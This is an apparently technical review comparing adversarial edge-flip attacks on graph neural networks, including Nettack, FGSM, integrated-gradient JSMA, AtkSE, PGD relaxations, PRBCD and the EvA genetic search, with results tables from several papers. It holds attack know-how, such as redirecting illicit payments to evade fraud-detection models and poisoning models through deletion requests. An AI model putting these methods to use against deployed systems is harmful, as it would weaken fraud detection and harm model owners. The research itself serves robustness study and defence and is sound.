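Flipping the edge between m and n changes only those two nodes' degrees, and every affected route passes through one of them. Nettack subtracts the old terms for m and n, adds the new ones and rescales the result if u or v is an endpoint of that edge. In the graph of three papers, the entry of a with itself is ½(½ + ⅓) = 0.417. After a–c is inserted, it is ⅓(⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = 0.333. Updating each entry takes constant time regardless of graph size, and most entries in the row are zero because the target's score depends only on nodes within two steps.

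Nettack scores all permitted flips this way, makes the best one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Its scores are exact only for one flip at a time, on a model without the ReLU and with fixed weights. However, Zügner and colleagues then retrain the real model on the altered graph.

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" compared Nettack with a version of FGSM restricted to binary changes and with an attack that connected the target to random nodes of other classes. In each of five random splits of the data, the attacks targeted 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 others. The budget for each target was its degree plus two changes. The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly. The PolBlogs dataset in the table is a network of US political blogs.

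| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random insertion | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Zügner and colleagues attribute the difference between Nettack and FGSM to gradients being poorly suited to discrete data. But the difference is tiny on the two citation networks. Out of 200 targets, FGSM failed on about four more than Nettack on Cora-ML and ten more on CiteSeer. Both attacks came close to the maximum possible damage, which left little room for a larger gap.

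On PolBlogs, however, FGSM left about 70 more targets intact than Nettack did. It also did slightly worse than random insertion, though the difference of ten targets in 200 could be chance. The blogs have no text features, so Nettack's lead there can't come from changing words.

The sparse-node errors described above don't explain this result, because PolBlogs is the densest of the three networks, with an average degree of 27 compared with 6 on Cora-ML and 4 on CiteSeer. The larger budget may explain it. A target of average degree gets 29 flips on PolBlogs but about six to eight on the citation networks. If FGSM chooses all 29 flips from one gradient, it ignores how each flip changes the value of the others, whereas Nettack re-scores the candidates after every flip. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of exact scores from the benefit of recomputing them.

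The gap also depends on the model under attack. When Zügner and colleagues tested the same altered graphs on a Column Network, a different kind of GNN, 17% of Cora-ML targets were still classified correctly after Nettack and 18% after FGSM. For DeepWalk, which learns from random walks on the graph and ignores features, the figures were 2% and 10% on Cora-ML, and 6% and 37% on PolBlogs.

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) later found no gap between FGSM and Nettack on the citation networks Cora-ML and CiteSeer. They attacked 40 nodes in each network and retrained the GCN. After either attack, it classified one of the 40 nodes correctly on each dataset.

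### How close a gradient comes to the best single flip

When the budget is small enough, checking every possible flip shows how close a gradient-based attack comes to the true optimum. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) did this for a GCN with fixed weights, where the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target. The gradient-based attack, GradArgmax, changes the edge whose entry in A has the largest gradient.

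| Accuracy (%) | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Largest gradient | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Best deletion, by exhaustive search | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

On the three citation networks, the gradient achieved 93% to 95% of the largest possible drop in accuracy. On Finance, a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, it achieved about two thirds.

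These results set a limit on how badly gradients mislead, but the test was easy. It allowed only a single deletion, so the attacker never had to compare deletions with insertions or account for interactions between changes. In the plain averaging model, the gradient ranks the deletions at one node perfectly.

The same paper found that GradArgmax did much worse on another task, in which the model looks at a whole random graph and predicts whether it has one, two or three connected components. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the model with five rounds of message passing was 97.9% accurate. GradArgmax lowered this to 75.5%, while a search that used only the model's outputs lowered it to 42.5%. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes with four rounds, accuracy after GradArgmax was 95.8%, slightly higher than the 95.1% after random changes. The paper suggests that the final pooling, which combines all nodes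 into one result, spreads the gradient so evenly that it hardly distinguishes between most edges. If so, the length of the step involved in adding or removing an edge is only part of the problem here.

Zhang and colleagues compared the flips chosen by exact scoring and by Metattack at each step of an attack. The attacker wants a model to treat two groups unequally, and measures success by the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. On a Facebook network with 1,045 users, both methods received the same graph and the same surrogate at every step, so only the choice of flip differed. Exact scoring raised the objective in 28 steps and lowered it in one, while Metattack raised it in five and lowered it in five.

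That is the most direct evidence that a gradient can pick harmful flips in a real attack, but some of Metattack's failures may come from using a substitute objective. The true objective, a difference between two rates, changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. Metattack has to follow a smoothed version based on probabilities, while exact scoring can use the objective itself. Exact scoring lowered the objective in only one step, probably because Zhang and colleagues adjust their scores to keep the model's overall accuracy nearly unchanged.

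### Averaging the gradient along the edge

An attacker can also keep using gradients but measure them at several points between 0 and 1. The idea comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which explains predictions by dividing a model's output among its inputs. The paper points out that a gradient at one point can miss an input's effect entirely. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there.

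Their method, integrated gradients, draws a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along it:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

These values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If only one input differs from the baseline, its value must equal the whole change in the output. For a single edge this is just the fundamental theorem of calculus:

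∫₀¹ L′(a) da = L(1) − L(0).

In the wrong-sign example, the slope starts at −0.116 and ends at 0.159. Its average over the interval is 0.089, which equals the effect of inserting the edge. In practice the attacker adds up the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300.

But an attacker can find the exact effect of one edge without an integral. Running the model once with the edge and once without gives L(1) − L(0) directly, and takes less computation than even a few gradients. Averaging gradients saves computation only if each gradient is computed for many edges at once, but when many edges change together, the average no longer gives each edge's exact effect.

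Wu and colleagues score edges with integrated gradients. For deletions, they start from an empty adjacency matrix and scale all edges up together to the actual graph. For insertions, the path runs between the actual graph and a matrix full of ones. About 20 gradient computations then give a score for every pair of nodes. The scores still sum to the total change in the model's output along the path, a property called completeness, but the score of one edge no longer equals the effect of flipping it. Suppose the model's output is the product of two edge weights, both equal to 1. Deleting either edge lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients along the common path split this change between the edges and give each 0.5, while the ordinary gradient gives each the correct value of 1.

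A path that changes edges together can reveal their interactions, though. For the ReLU unit at −1.5, raising both edge weights together activates the unit three quarters of the way along the path, so each edge receives a score of 0.25, where the ordinary gradient was zero. This works well when only those two edges change. A path that ends at a complete graph changes millions of edges, and most of it runs through graphs far denser than any the attacker could produce.

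Wu and colleagues checked their scores on one target by deleting its surrounding edges one at a time. Most deletions had almost no effect, but ordinary gradients gave nearly every edge some importance. Integrated gradients with 20 steps closely matched the real effects. They then used both kinds of gradient in JSMA, an attack that uses the gradients of the model's class scores to choose which inputs to change. For 100 random targets on each of three datasets, the retrained model still classified the following shares correctly:

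| Gradient used in JSMA | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original graph | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The integrated version was better on every dataset, but the ordinary version already succeeded on at least 94% of targets. In the smaller test with 40 targets, the two versions tied on Cora-ML and differed by one node on CiteSeer. The integrated version still produced a lower average margin, at −0.90 compared with −0.83 on Cora-ML and −0.88 compared with −0.81 on CiteSeer.

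In the same paper, Wu and colleagues propose a defence that makes attacks harder by removing, before training, every edge between two documents with no words in common. With this defence on Cora-ML, 75% of targets survived the integrated attack, 77.5% survived ordinary JSMA, 62.5% FGSM and 60% Nettack. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so these figures may reflect which edges each method chose. Still, the integrated attack's more accurate gradients did not make it the strongest attack against this defence.

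### Averaging for a short list of edges

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, object that scoring every pair of nodes with several gradients takes too much computation for anything but evasion attacks on small graphs. This is true if each edge is varied separately. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, so computing gradients at five points per pair would take over 18 million gradient computations to choose one flip. Their attack, AtkSE, therefore averages gradients only for a short list of candidate pairs.

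At each step, the attack computes an ordinary gradient and discards every flip whose gradient has the wrong sign. It keeps the 64 flips with the largest remaining gradients and splits them into batches of 16. For each batch, it sets all 16 edge weights to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn and averages each edge's gradient over the five values. It then makes the flip with the best average. Liu and colleagues call this edge discrete sampling.

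Five points are enough to correct the sign in the earlier example, giving an estimate of 0.114 for the true effect of 0.089. But AtkSE would never compute that estimate, because its first filter would already have discarded the edge. Edge sampling only reorders flips that already look good at the original graph, so it can't recover one that looks bad there. It also can't detect the pair of edges at the ReLU unit unless both are shortlisted and placed in the same batch.

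Batching brings back a little of the error that comes from changing several edges at once. Liu and colleagues argue that this error is negligible because two edges among millions of possible pairs will rarely share a node. That would be true of random pairs, but the 64 pairs with the largest gradients may well cluster around a few vulnerable nodes.

The saving in compute is also modest. Four batches at five points take 20 gradient computations, whereas scoring the 64 candidates exactly would take 64 plain runs of the model. A gradient computation usually takes two to three times as much compute as a plain run, so the 20 are equivalent to about 40 to 60 plain runs, and exact scoring has no approximation error. Both methods keep the surrogate's weights fixed while the edge changes, so neither includes the effect of retraining, which matters in the poisoning attacks that Liu and colleagues study.

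They allowed flips equal to 5% of the edges and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph. Metattack is the stronger of the two variants they tested.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Random flips | 81.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| Metattack | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
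| AtkSE without edge sampling | 74.6 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |

Edge sampling removed about one more point of accuracy on each dataset, a small gain beside the 6 to 20 points that Metattack removed with ordinary gradients. Against GraphSAGE, another common GNN, the effect of edge sampling ranged from a loss of 0.2 points on Cora-ML to a gain of 2.0 on PolBlogs, where the full attack was still weaker than Metattack.

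Liu and colleagues also plotted the gradient for four edges as each edge's weight went from 0 to 1. All four curves were smooth. The usual single-point estimate was too high for three of the edges and too low for the fourth.

### Noise in the gradient itself

AtkSE's other two components address errors that have little to do with step length. One source of error is the randomness of training. Liu and colleagues trained the surrogate 500 times on the same graph from different initial weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 for one edge and 0.007 for the other, and flipping the edge with the larger average did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trains the surrogate only once may pick the wrong edge.

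Averaging gradients over many trained surrogates would fix this but take a lot of computation. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the accumulated gradient from the previous step to the new gradient. The old gradients are still informative because the graph changes by only one edge between steps, and reusing them requires no extra training because the surrogate is retrained after each flip anyway.

The other source of noise is the features. On CiteSeer, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the attributes of an edge's two endpoints and their neighbours. The edge's gradient fluctuated visibly, even though noise this small doesn't alter what a document is about. AtkSE averages the gradient over five slightly noisy copies of the features.

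In ablations averaged over four datasets and two target models, removing the accumulated gradient weakened the attack by 0.9 points, removing edge sampling by 0.8, and removing the noisy copies by 0.5. The accumulated gradient and the noisy copies both steady the gradient, so more than half of the combined improvement came from steadier gradients. An attack on features through a retrained surrogate would face the same training noise, but a white-box evasion attack would not.

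## The case that treating edges as fractions repairs the problem

The methods in the previous section flip whole edges and try to score the flips more accurately. Xu and colleagues instead let every edge take a fractional weight during the search. The attacker can then take small steps, as with real-valued features, and needs to convert the weights back to whole edges only once, at the end.

### From whole flips to fractions

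Each pair of nodes has a flip variable s, and the altered graph is

A′_ij = A_ij + C_ij s_ij,

where C_ij is 1 if the edge is absent and −1 if it is present. In a real attack s_ij is 0 or 1. The relaxation allows any value in between, so s_ij = 0.3 gives an absent edge a weight of 0.3 and lowers a present edge to 0.7. The nodes' degrees become fractional too.

The budget becomes Σ s_ij ≤ Δ. The allowed set is now a solid piece of the cube instead of a collection of isolated corners, so PGD can move through it. The update has the same form as for features:

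s(t) = Π( s(t−1) + η ∇L(s(t−1)) ).

Here L is the attacker's loss, summed over the nodes, and η is the step size. Xu and colleagues take 200 steps and try two losses, cross-entropy and the margin loss. They clip the margin loss so that it stops growing once the model misclassifies the node by a chosen amount.

### A projection that makes edges compete

With a box budget on features, the projection clips each entry separately. An edge budget ties all the entries together. To bring a point a back into the allowed set, the attacker has to solve

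minimise ½ Σ (s_i − a_i)² subject to 0 ≤ s_i ≤ 1 and Σ s_i ≤ Δ.

If clipping every entry to the range from 0 to 1 already satisfies the budget, that is the answer. Otherwise, put a price μ on each unit of budget by adding μ(Σ s_i − Δ) to the objective. The problem then splits into one small problem per entry, ½(s_i − a_i)² + μs_i, whose lowest point is a_i − μ. The nearest allowed point is therefore

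s_i = clip(a_i − μ),

with the same μ for every entry and a total of exactly Δ.

Suppose a gradient step leaves three flip variables at (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and the budget is one flip. The total is 1.8, so the attacker has to remove 0.8. Subtracting a third of that from each entry gives about (0.633, 0.333, 0.033). If the third value had been 0.2, an equal subtraction would have pushed it below zero. It is set to 0 instead, and the amount subtracted from the other two, μ, becomes 0.25, which gives (0.65, 0.35, 0).

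The attacker doesn't know in advance which of the millions of entries will hit a limit, but the total falls as μ rises, so bisection finds the right value. If the starting interval has width 2, bisection locates μ to within a millionth after 21 halvings.

### Returning to a whole graph

At the end, Xu and colleagues treat each fraction as the probability of making that flip. They draw 20 graphs at random, discard those that exceed the budget and keep the one with the most misclassified nodes.

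The budget holds only on average, so some draws exceed it. With the probabilities (0.633, 0.333, 0.033), about 24% of draws contain no flip, 53% contain exactly one and 23% contain two or more. On Cora, a budget of 5% of the edges is about 270 flips. Slightly under half of the draws exceed that budget if the search ends with it spread over many small fractions, but hardly any do if nearly all the variables have reached 0 or 1.

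The attacker makes the final choice by the damage each whole graph does, so it never relies on a fractional loss alone. But the draws can still miss good graphs. In the three-flip example, the third flip might be the most damaging one to make alone. Only 0.8% of draws contain that flip and no other, so 20 draws have about a 15% chance of producing that graph. The attacker also draws each flip independently, so if two flips work only together and each has a probability of 0.5, half of all draws waste a flip by including just one of them.

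The best fractional solution may also have no equivalent among graphs whose edges are either present or absent. In the earlier wrong-sign example, an attacker who wants to lower the target's output would choose an edge weight of 0.15. Rounding that weight to 0 loses the gain, and rounding it to 1 raises the output.

The same example shows that the relaxation only partly repairs the problem. An attacker who wants to raise the output should insert the edge, but the slope is negative at a weight of zero, so PGD leaves the weight there. If the weight started at 0.2, PGD would raise it to 1. The relaxation lets the attacker choose the starting point and lets changes to other edges alter the slope along the way, but it doesn't correct the first gradient.

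### Rounding too early

The attacker has to wait until the end to round the edges. Suppose an edge starts at 0 and a gradient step raises it to 0.2. If the attacker rounds straight away, the edge returns to 0 and the next step starts from the same graph with the same gradient. If the attacker doesn't round, three such steps would take the edge past one half.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, use this argument to justify a different relaxation. They give each possible edge an unrestricted variable and pass it through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Small updates accumulate in the unrestricted variable, and the attacker rounds only after the last step. They present this as an alternative to standard PGD, which they describe as rounding at every step. But Xu and colleagues' PGD doesn't round at every step either, because its projection returns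 to the fractional set, where a value such as 0.2 can stay unchanged.

The attacker adds nodes to the training graph and later uses privacy law to demand their deletion. The model's owner then applies approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the deleted nodes' influence without retraining from scratch. This adjustment ruins the model. In the experiments, the new nodes made up 5% of the node count and had up to five edges each. The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after the owner unlearned them with GIF, a method that estimates the influence of each deleted node.

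| Dataset | Before unlearning (%) | After unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 61.0 |
| CiteSeer | 73.8 | 20.7 |
| PubMed | 83.5 | 24.4 |
| Flickr | 43.2 | 28.6 |

It is unclear how much the sigmoid contributes to these large drops, because the attacker optimises the new nodes' features together with their edges, and Zhang and colleagues did not run a version that rounds at every step. With gradient ascent, another unlearning method, even randomly chosen nodes lowered accuracy on Cora from 83.0% to 51.7%, while the optimised nodes lowered it from 82.6% to 47.9%.

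Their rounding is also cruder than random draws. The search applies the edge budget only at the end, when it keeps the five largest entries for each new node. If the sigmoid variables start near zero, every new node begins with a half-weight edge to every other node. On Cora, those edges have a total weight of more than 1,350 per new node, but only five are kept. Keeping the largest entries gives the allowed graph closest to the fractional one, but that graph may not be the most damaging.

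### The 2019 results

Xu and colleagues tested their attack on a GCN with fixed weights and allowed the attack to change up to 5% of the edges. Their greedy baseline is a version of Metattack that doesn't retrain the model. DICE, a simpler baseline, deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The table gives the share of 1,000 test nodes that the model misclassified, averaged over five splits.

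| Attack | Cora (%) | CiteSeer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

On Cora, the greedy attack added 7.0 points of error and PGD added 9.8, or 40% more. The standard deviations were at most half a point. Some of PGD's lead may come from its last step, which picks the best of 20 graphs, while the greedy attack produces only one.

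The results were less clear when the model could be retrained. Here, Xu and colleagues alternate between updating the model's weights on the altered graph and updating the fractions. On Cora, the retrained model misclassified 30.5% to 30.8% of nodes, compared with 29.6% under Metattack. On CiteSeer, it misclassified 37.5% to 39.6%, compared with 39.7% under Metattack. Xu and colleagues caution that their alternating procedure may leave the model poorly trained, which would raise its error for reasons unrelated to the attack.

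A differentiable attack can also run inside the training loop. Xu and colleagues trained a GCN against PGD with a 5% budget, which lowered its error under attack from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora without hurting its accuracy on the clean graph. The training gave little protection against an attack with a 10% budget, which caused 32.1% error, compared with 32.7% for an undefended model.

### Taking back an early choice

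A greedy attack commits to each flip as soon as it makes it. PGD can raise an edge's weight in the first few steps and lower it again later. Suppose that flip A alone does 3 units of damage and flips B and C do 2.5 each. A harms many of the same nodes as B and C, so combining it with either one loses 2 units. For fractional flips, let the damage be

3a + 2.5b + 2.5c − 2ab − 2ac.

With a budget of two flips, a greedy attacker makes A first and then B or C, for a total of 3.5. Making B and C would do 5. PGD with a step size of 0.1, starting from zero, takes the following path:

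| After step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Edge A has the largest weight at first because its gradient at the original graph is the largest. That gradient shrinks as edges B and C gain weight. Once the three weights use up the budget, the projection subtracts the same amount from each, which is more than A's gradient step adds, so A's weight falls.

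This outcome depends on the starting point. If PGD starts at (1, 0.5, 0.5), which also uses the whole budget, it stays there, although the damage is only 3.5. Revising earlier choices helps the attacker avoid some of the traps in a greedy search, but the relaxed problem has its own local maxima.

### Too many pairs to store

PGD on edges needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, including the pairs without an edge. A GNN normally stores only the edges that exist, which takes little memory because most pairs have none. Geisler and colleagues compared the two ways of storing a graph:

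| Dataset | Nodes | All pairs | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack also has to store intermediate results, so PubMed already requires about 20 GB.

Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD) optimises over only a random block of node pairs at a time. Its memory use therefore grows with the size of the block, which has to be larger than the budget, instead of with the square of the number of nodes. All flip variables in the block start at zero. After each gradient step and projection, the attacker keeps the pairs whose variables are above zero and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the variables are above zero, the attacker replaces the half of the block with the lowest values.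 After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs and continues PGD on the final block with shrinking steps. The attacker then returns to the round with the highest loss and uses its flip variables to sample graphs without fractional edges.

In a graph with 170,000 nodes, a block of a million node pairs covers only 0.007% of the about 14 billion possible pairs. Such a small block can still work because the attacker needs enough good flips, not the best ones in the graph. Geisler and colleagues found that PRBCD matched PGD on small graphs over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though extra rounds could make up for a smaller block.

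An attack on the whole Products graph changed about 2% of its edges and pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a model achieves when it ignores the edges. Attacks on single nodes in Papers100M, using a GNN designed for very large graphs, ran on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

SGA, an earlier attack on single targets, considers only edge flips within a small subgraph and computes them on a GCN without the ReLU. When the victim was also a GCN without the ReLU and the budget was half the target's degree, PRBCD succeeded on 57% of Cora-ML targets and SGA on 43%.

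### Choosing which nodes to attack

When one budget covers a whole graph, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can waste edge flips on nodes that are already misclassified, just as it can waste a shared feature budget. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a node's margin m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). This is about 0.05 for a node the model classifies correctly by a margin of 3 and about 0.95 for a node it misclassifies by 3.

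The clipped margin loss has a different weakness. Its gradient is equally strong for every correctly classified node, however secure, and falls to zero once the node is misclassified. The gradient then stops adding weight to the edges that caused the misclassification, but each projection still subtracts μ from them. After a few steps, their weights are so low that the model classifies the node correctly again. Geisler and colleagues saw accuracy oscillate during attacks with this loss.

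The tanh-margin loss that they recommend avoids both problems. It is

L = −tanh(m),

with the margin m measured on the scores before softmax. Its gradient has a size of 1 − tanh²(m), which is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at a margin of 1 or −1, and 0.01 at 3 or −3. A node that has just crossed the boundary therefore still receives enough gradient to stay on the wrong side.

The choice of loss changes the comparison between PGD and greedy attacks. A GCN had 82.7% accuracy on Cora-ML before Geisler and colleagues changed up to 10% of the edges, and the table gives its accuracy afterward. The greedy attack makes the edge flips with the largest gradients. Masked cross-entropy counts only nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

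| Loss | Greedy (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Clipped margin | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh-margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

With cross-entropy, PGD is the stronger attack, as in the 2019 experiments. With the best loss for each method, the greedy attack wins by about two points. Masked cross-entropy suits the greedy attack because a greedy attacker never takes weight away from a flip, so misclassified nodes don't go back to being classified correctly. Xu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't establish that fractions beat greedy flips in general. Replacing cross-entropy with the best loss for PGD improved the attack by nearly 6 points, more than the gap between the two methods in either study.

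PRBCD reduced accuracy to 64.5%, so considering only some of the pairs did not make it weaker than ordinary PGD. The greedy version of the block method reduced accuracy further, to 62.2%. When Geisler and colleagues applied the flips computed on this GCN to eight other models, most of them built to resist attacks, PGD's flips did more damage than the greedy ones on five and less on three. Akhondzadeh and colleagues have since beaten PRBCD with an evolutionary search over whole flips.

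### Models that accept only whole edges

A GCN accepts fractional edges without any changes, but many newer models don't. In a graph transformer, every node can attend to every other node, and information about the edges enters through encodings of the graph's structure. Graphormer, for example, learns a separate vector for each possible degree. A node of degree 3.4 has no vector to look up, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

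Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built relaxations for five graph transformers. Each relaxed model has to give the same output as the original when every edge is either 0 or 1, change continuously between those values, and take little extra computation. The relaxations interpolate between the vectors for whole-number degrees, so a node of degree 3.4 gets 60% of the vector for degree 3 and 40% of the vector for degree 4.

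Graphormer also uses the number of steps in the shortest path between two nodes. To make this continuous, Foth and colleagues give an edge of weight w a length of 1/w, so a low-weight edge is long, and interpolate between whole-number distances. If two nodes are three steps apart, a new edge between them doesn't shorten their distance until its weight passes one third. This encoding therefore can't provide a gradient for an insertion that starts at zero, and the gradient has to come from another part of the model, such as the node degrees. Deletions are easier, because lowering an existing edge's weight from 1 to 0.8 immediately increases its length to 1.25.

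SAN, another of the five, uses one set of attention weights for connected pairs and another for unconnected pairs. Attention weights set how much each node draws on each other node. Foth and colleagues let every pair belong partly to both sets by adding the logarithm of the edge weight to one attention score and the logarithm of one minus that weight to the other. SAN's structural encodings were harder to relax because they come from the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which can change greatly after a tiny change in an edge when two eigenvalues coincide. Foth and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation. A third model, GRIT, encodes random-walk probabilities, which need no special treatment because they are well defined for fractional edges.

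The attacks were tested on CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with six clusters each, in which the model sees the label of one node per cluster. The attacks could change at most 1% of the edges. The ranges cover different combinations of relaxations.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Random flips | PRBCD with relaxations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9 | 66.5 | 46.8–52.6 |
| GRIT | 79.0 | 69.1 | 44.1–49.5 |
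| SAN | 76.1 | 65.7 | 53.9–57.1 |

Most of the chosen flips involved the labelled nodes, where a small change should matter most. Using every relaxation at once did not always produce the strongest attack.

On a fake-news dataset, each graph is a tree of users who retweeted a story, and the attacker adds users from other trees. With a 10% budget, the relaxed attack cut Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to about 38%, while random additions cut it to 61.5%. On SAN, however, random additions lowered accuracy from 98% to 87.5%, while none of the relaxed attacks got it below 89.5%. On another dataset, flips computed on a GCN and transferred to SAN also did more damage than the relaxed attack. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise to the gradient, or that SAN's relaxed loss may be harder to optimise. SAN's high accuracy under the relaxed attack is therefore weak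 evidence that the model is robust.

### Rewiring payments

In financial networks, two accounts may exchange many payments. An adjacency matrix merges these into one entry, so a fractional entry can't single out one payment. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment.

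The attacker in Heijmans and colleagues' work redirects payments to new receivers. Each payment j has a probability p_j of being redirected and a set of probabilities Q_j over the possible new receivers. With p_j = 0.4 and two candidates at 0.75 and 0.25, 60% of the payment goes to its original receiver, 30% to the first candidate and 10% to the second. The budget limits the sum of the p_j, so the projection is the same as for edge flips. At the end, the attacker samples graphs in which each payment has a single receiver and keeps the most damaging one. For large networks, they adapt PRBCD to sample blocks of payments and receivers.

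They first tested the attack on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts, where a GNN had to recognise patterns such as money moving in a circle. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average score over 11 patterns from 99% to 80%. For circles of five or six accounts, the score fell from near-perfect to below 60%. Random redirection lowered the score less for almost every pattern, even though it also kept the best of 25 draws. They did not compare the attack with a greedy attack or a search over whole redirections. Models trained against the attack kept a score of about 88%.

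A second set of experiments used simulated bank data and a more realistic attacker, who could redirect only illicit payments and only to other criminal accounts. The attack reduced the detection score by up to one fifth when the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments, and by less than 5% when the attacker redirected at most one in twenty. Random redirection under the same rules reduced the score much less. The results varied with the model and the data. On one dataset, redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered a second GNN's score by 24%, while random redirection lowered it by 4%. On the other dataset, the reductions were 3% and 2%.

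When Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker redirect any payment to any account, the gradient added less. Using the gradient to redirect 10% of all payments reduced the score by 39% to 70% across four datasets, while random redirection alone reduced it by 19% to 64%. On the two larger datasets, the reductions differed by less than six points.

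## The case for searching over whole edge flips

A relaxed attack searches over fractional edges, although the final graph needs whole ones, and follows a smooth loss, although the attacker wants to lower accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid both substitutions with EvA, a genetic algorithm that compares complete sets of whole edge flips. It starts from random sets, keeps those that cause the most errors, combines them and makes random changes. They conclude that gradient-based attacks are still far from the best possible.

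### An earlier genetic attack

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* used a genetic algorithm to search over whole edge flips in 2018. Each candidate was an altered graph, scored by the model's loss on it. To combine two candidates, the attacker kept the edges they shared and a random selection of the edges that only one of them had. A mutation moved one end of a flipped edge to another node. The population had 100 candidates and evolved for ten rounds, so the attacker evaluated only about 1,000 graphs.

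When the attacker could delete a single edge, the genetic attack and the gradient-based GradArgmax finished within 0.7 points of each other on all four datasets. Both came within 1.2 points of the best possible deletion, so a better search could have gained little. On the task of counting a graph's connected components, however, the genetic attack beat GradArgmax by 3 to 33 points in all twelve combinations of graph size and model depth.

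Gradient-based attacks later overtook it on node classification. Akhondzadeh and colleagues blame its choice of loss and its mutations, and keep the basic idea.

### How EvA searches

EvA assigns a number to every pair of nodes and represents a candidate as a list of Δ numbers that identify the pairs to flip, where Δ is the budget. A candidate therefore can't exceed the budget, and EvA doesn't need to project or round it. If the list contains the same pair twice, the candidate makes fewer flips than the budget allows.

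Lists also save memory. In the main experiments on Cora-ML, the attacked nodes are a random 10% of all nodes, or 281. About 19% of the edges touch at least one of them, and the budget is a percentage of those edges, so a 10% budget allows about 150 flips. A population of 1,024 lists takes about 154,000 numbers, while storing a yes or no for every pair of nodes in every candidate would take four billion.

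The attacker scores each list of edge flips by applying them, running the model and measuring accuracy on the attacked nodes. Accuracy has no useful gradient, but a search only has to compare candidates. With 281 nodes, each additional misclassification lowers accuracy by 0.36 percentage points, a small enough step to rank the lists.

The attacker keeps the best lists unchanged. To fill each remaining place, the attacker picks two lists at random, makes the better one a parent, and repeats this to get a second parent. Crossover cuts both parents at the same random positions and joins alternating pieces. With one cut in the middle, the parents (A, B, C, D) and (E, F, G, H) produce (A, B, G, H). The standard setting uses 30 cuts.

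Mutation then gives each flip a 1% chance of being replaced, which changes about one or two flips in a list of 150. The simplest version draws the replacement from all pairs of nodes, but EvA draws only from pairs that include at least one attacked node, which leaves about 750,000 of Cora-ML's 3.9 million pairs. Once the model misclassifies an attacked node, EvA also stops counting it toward this requirement, because another flip there gains nothing. The node can still be the other end of a pair, because it may help to mislead a neighbour.

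The restriction is a heuristic, because a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node also depends on edges two steps away. A flip between a target's neighbour and a third node can therefore change the target's prediction, but EvA won't propose it unless one of those two nodes is also a target.

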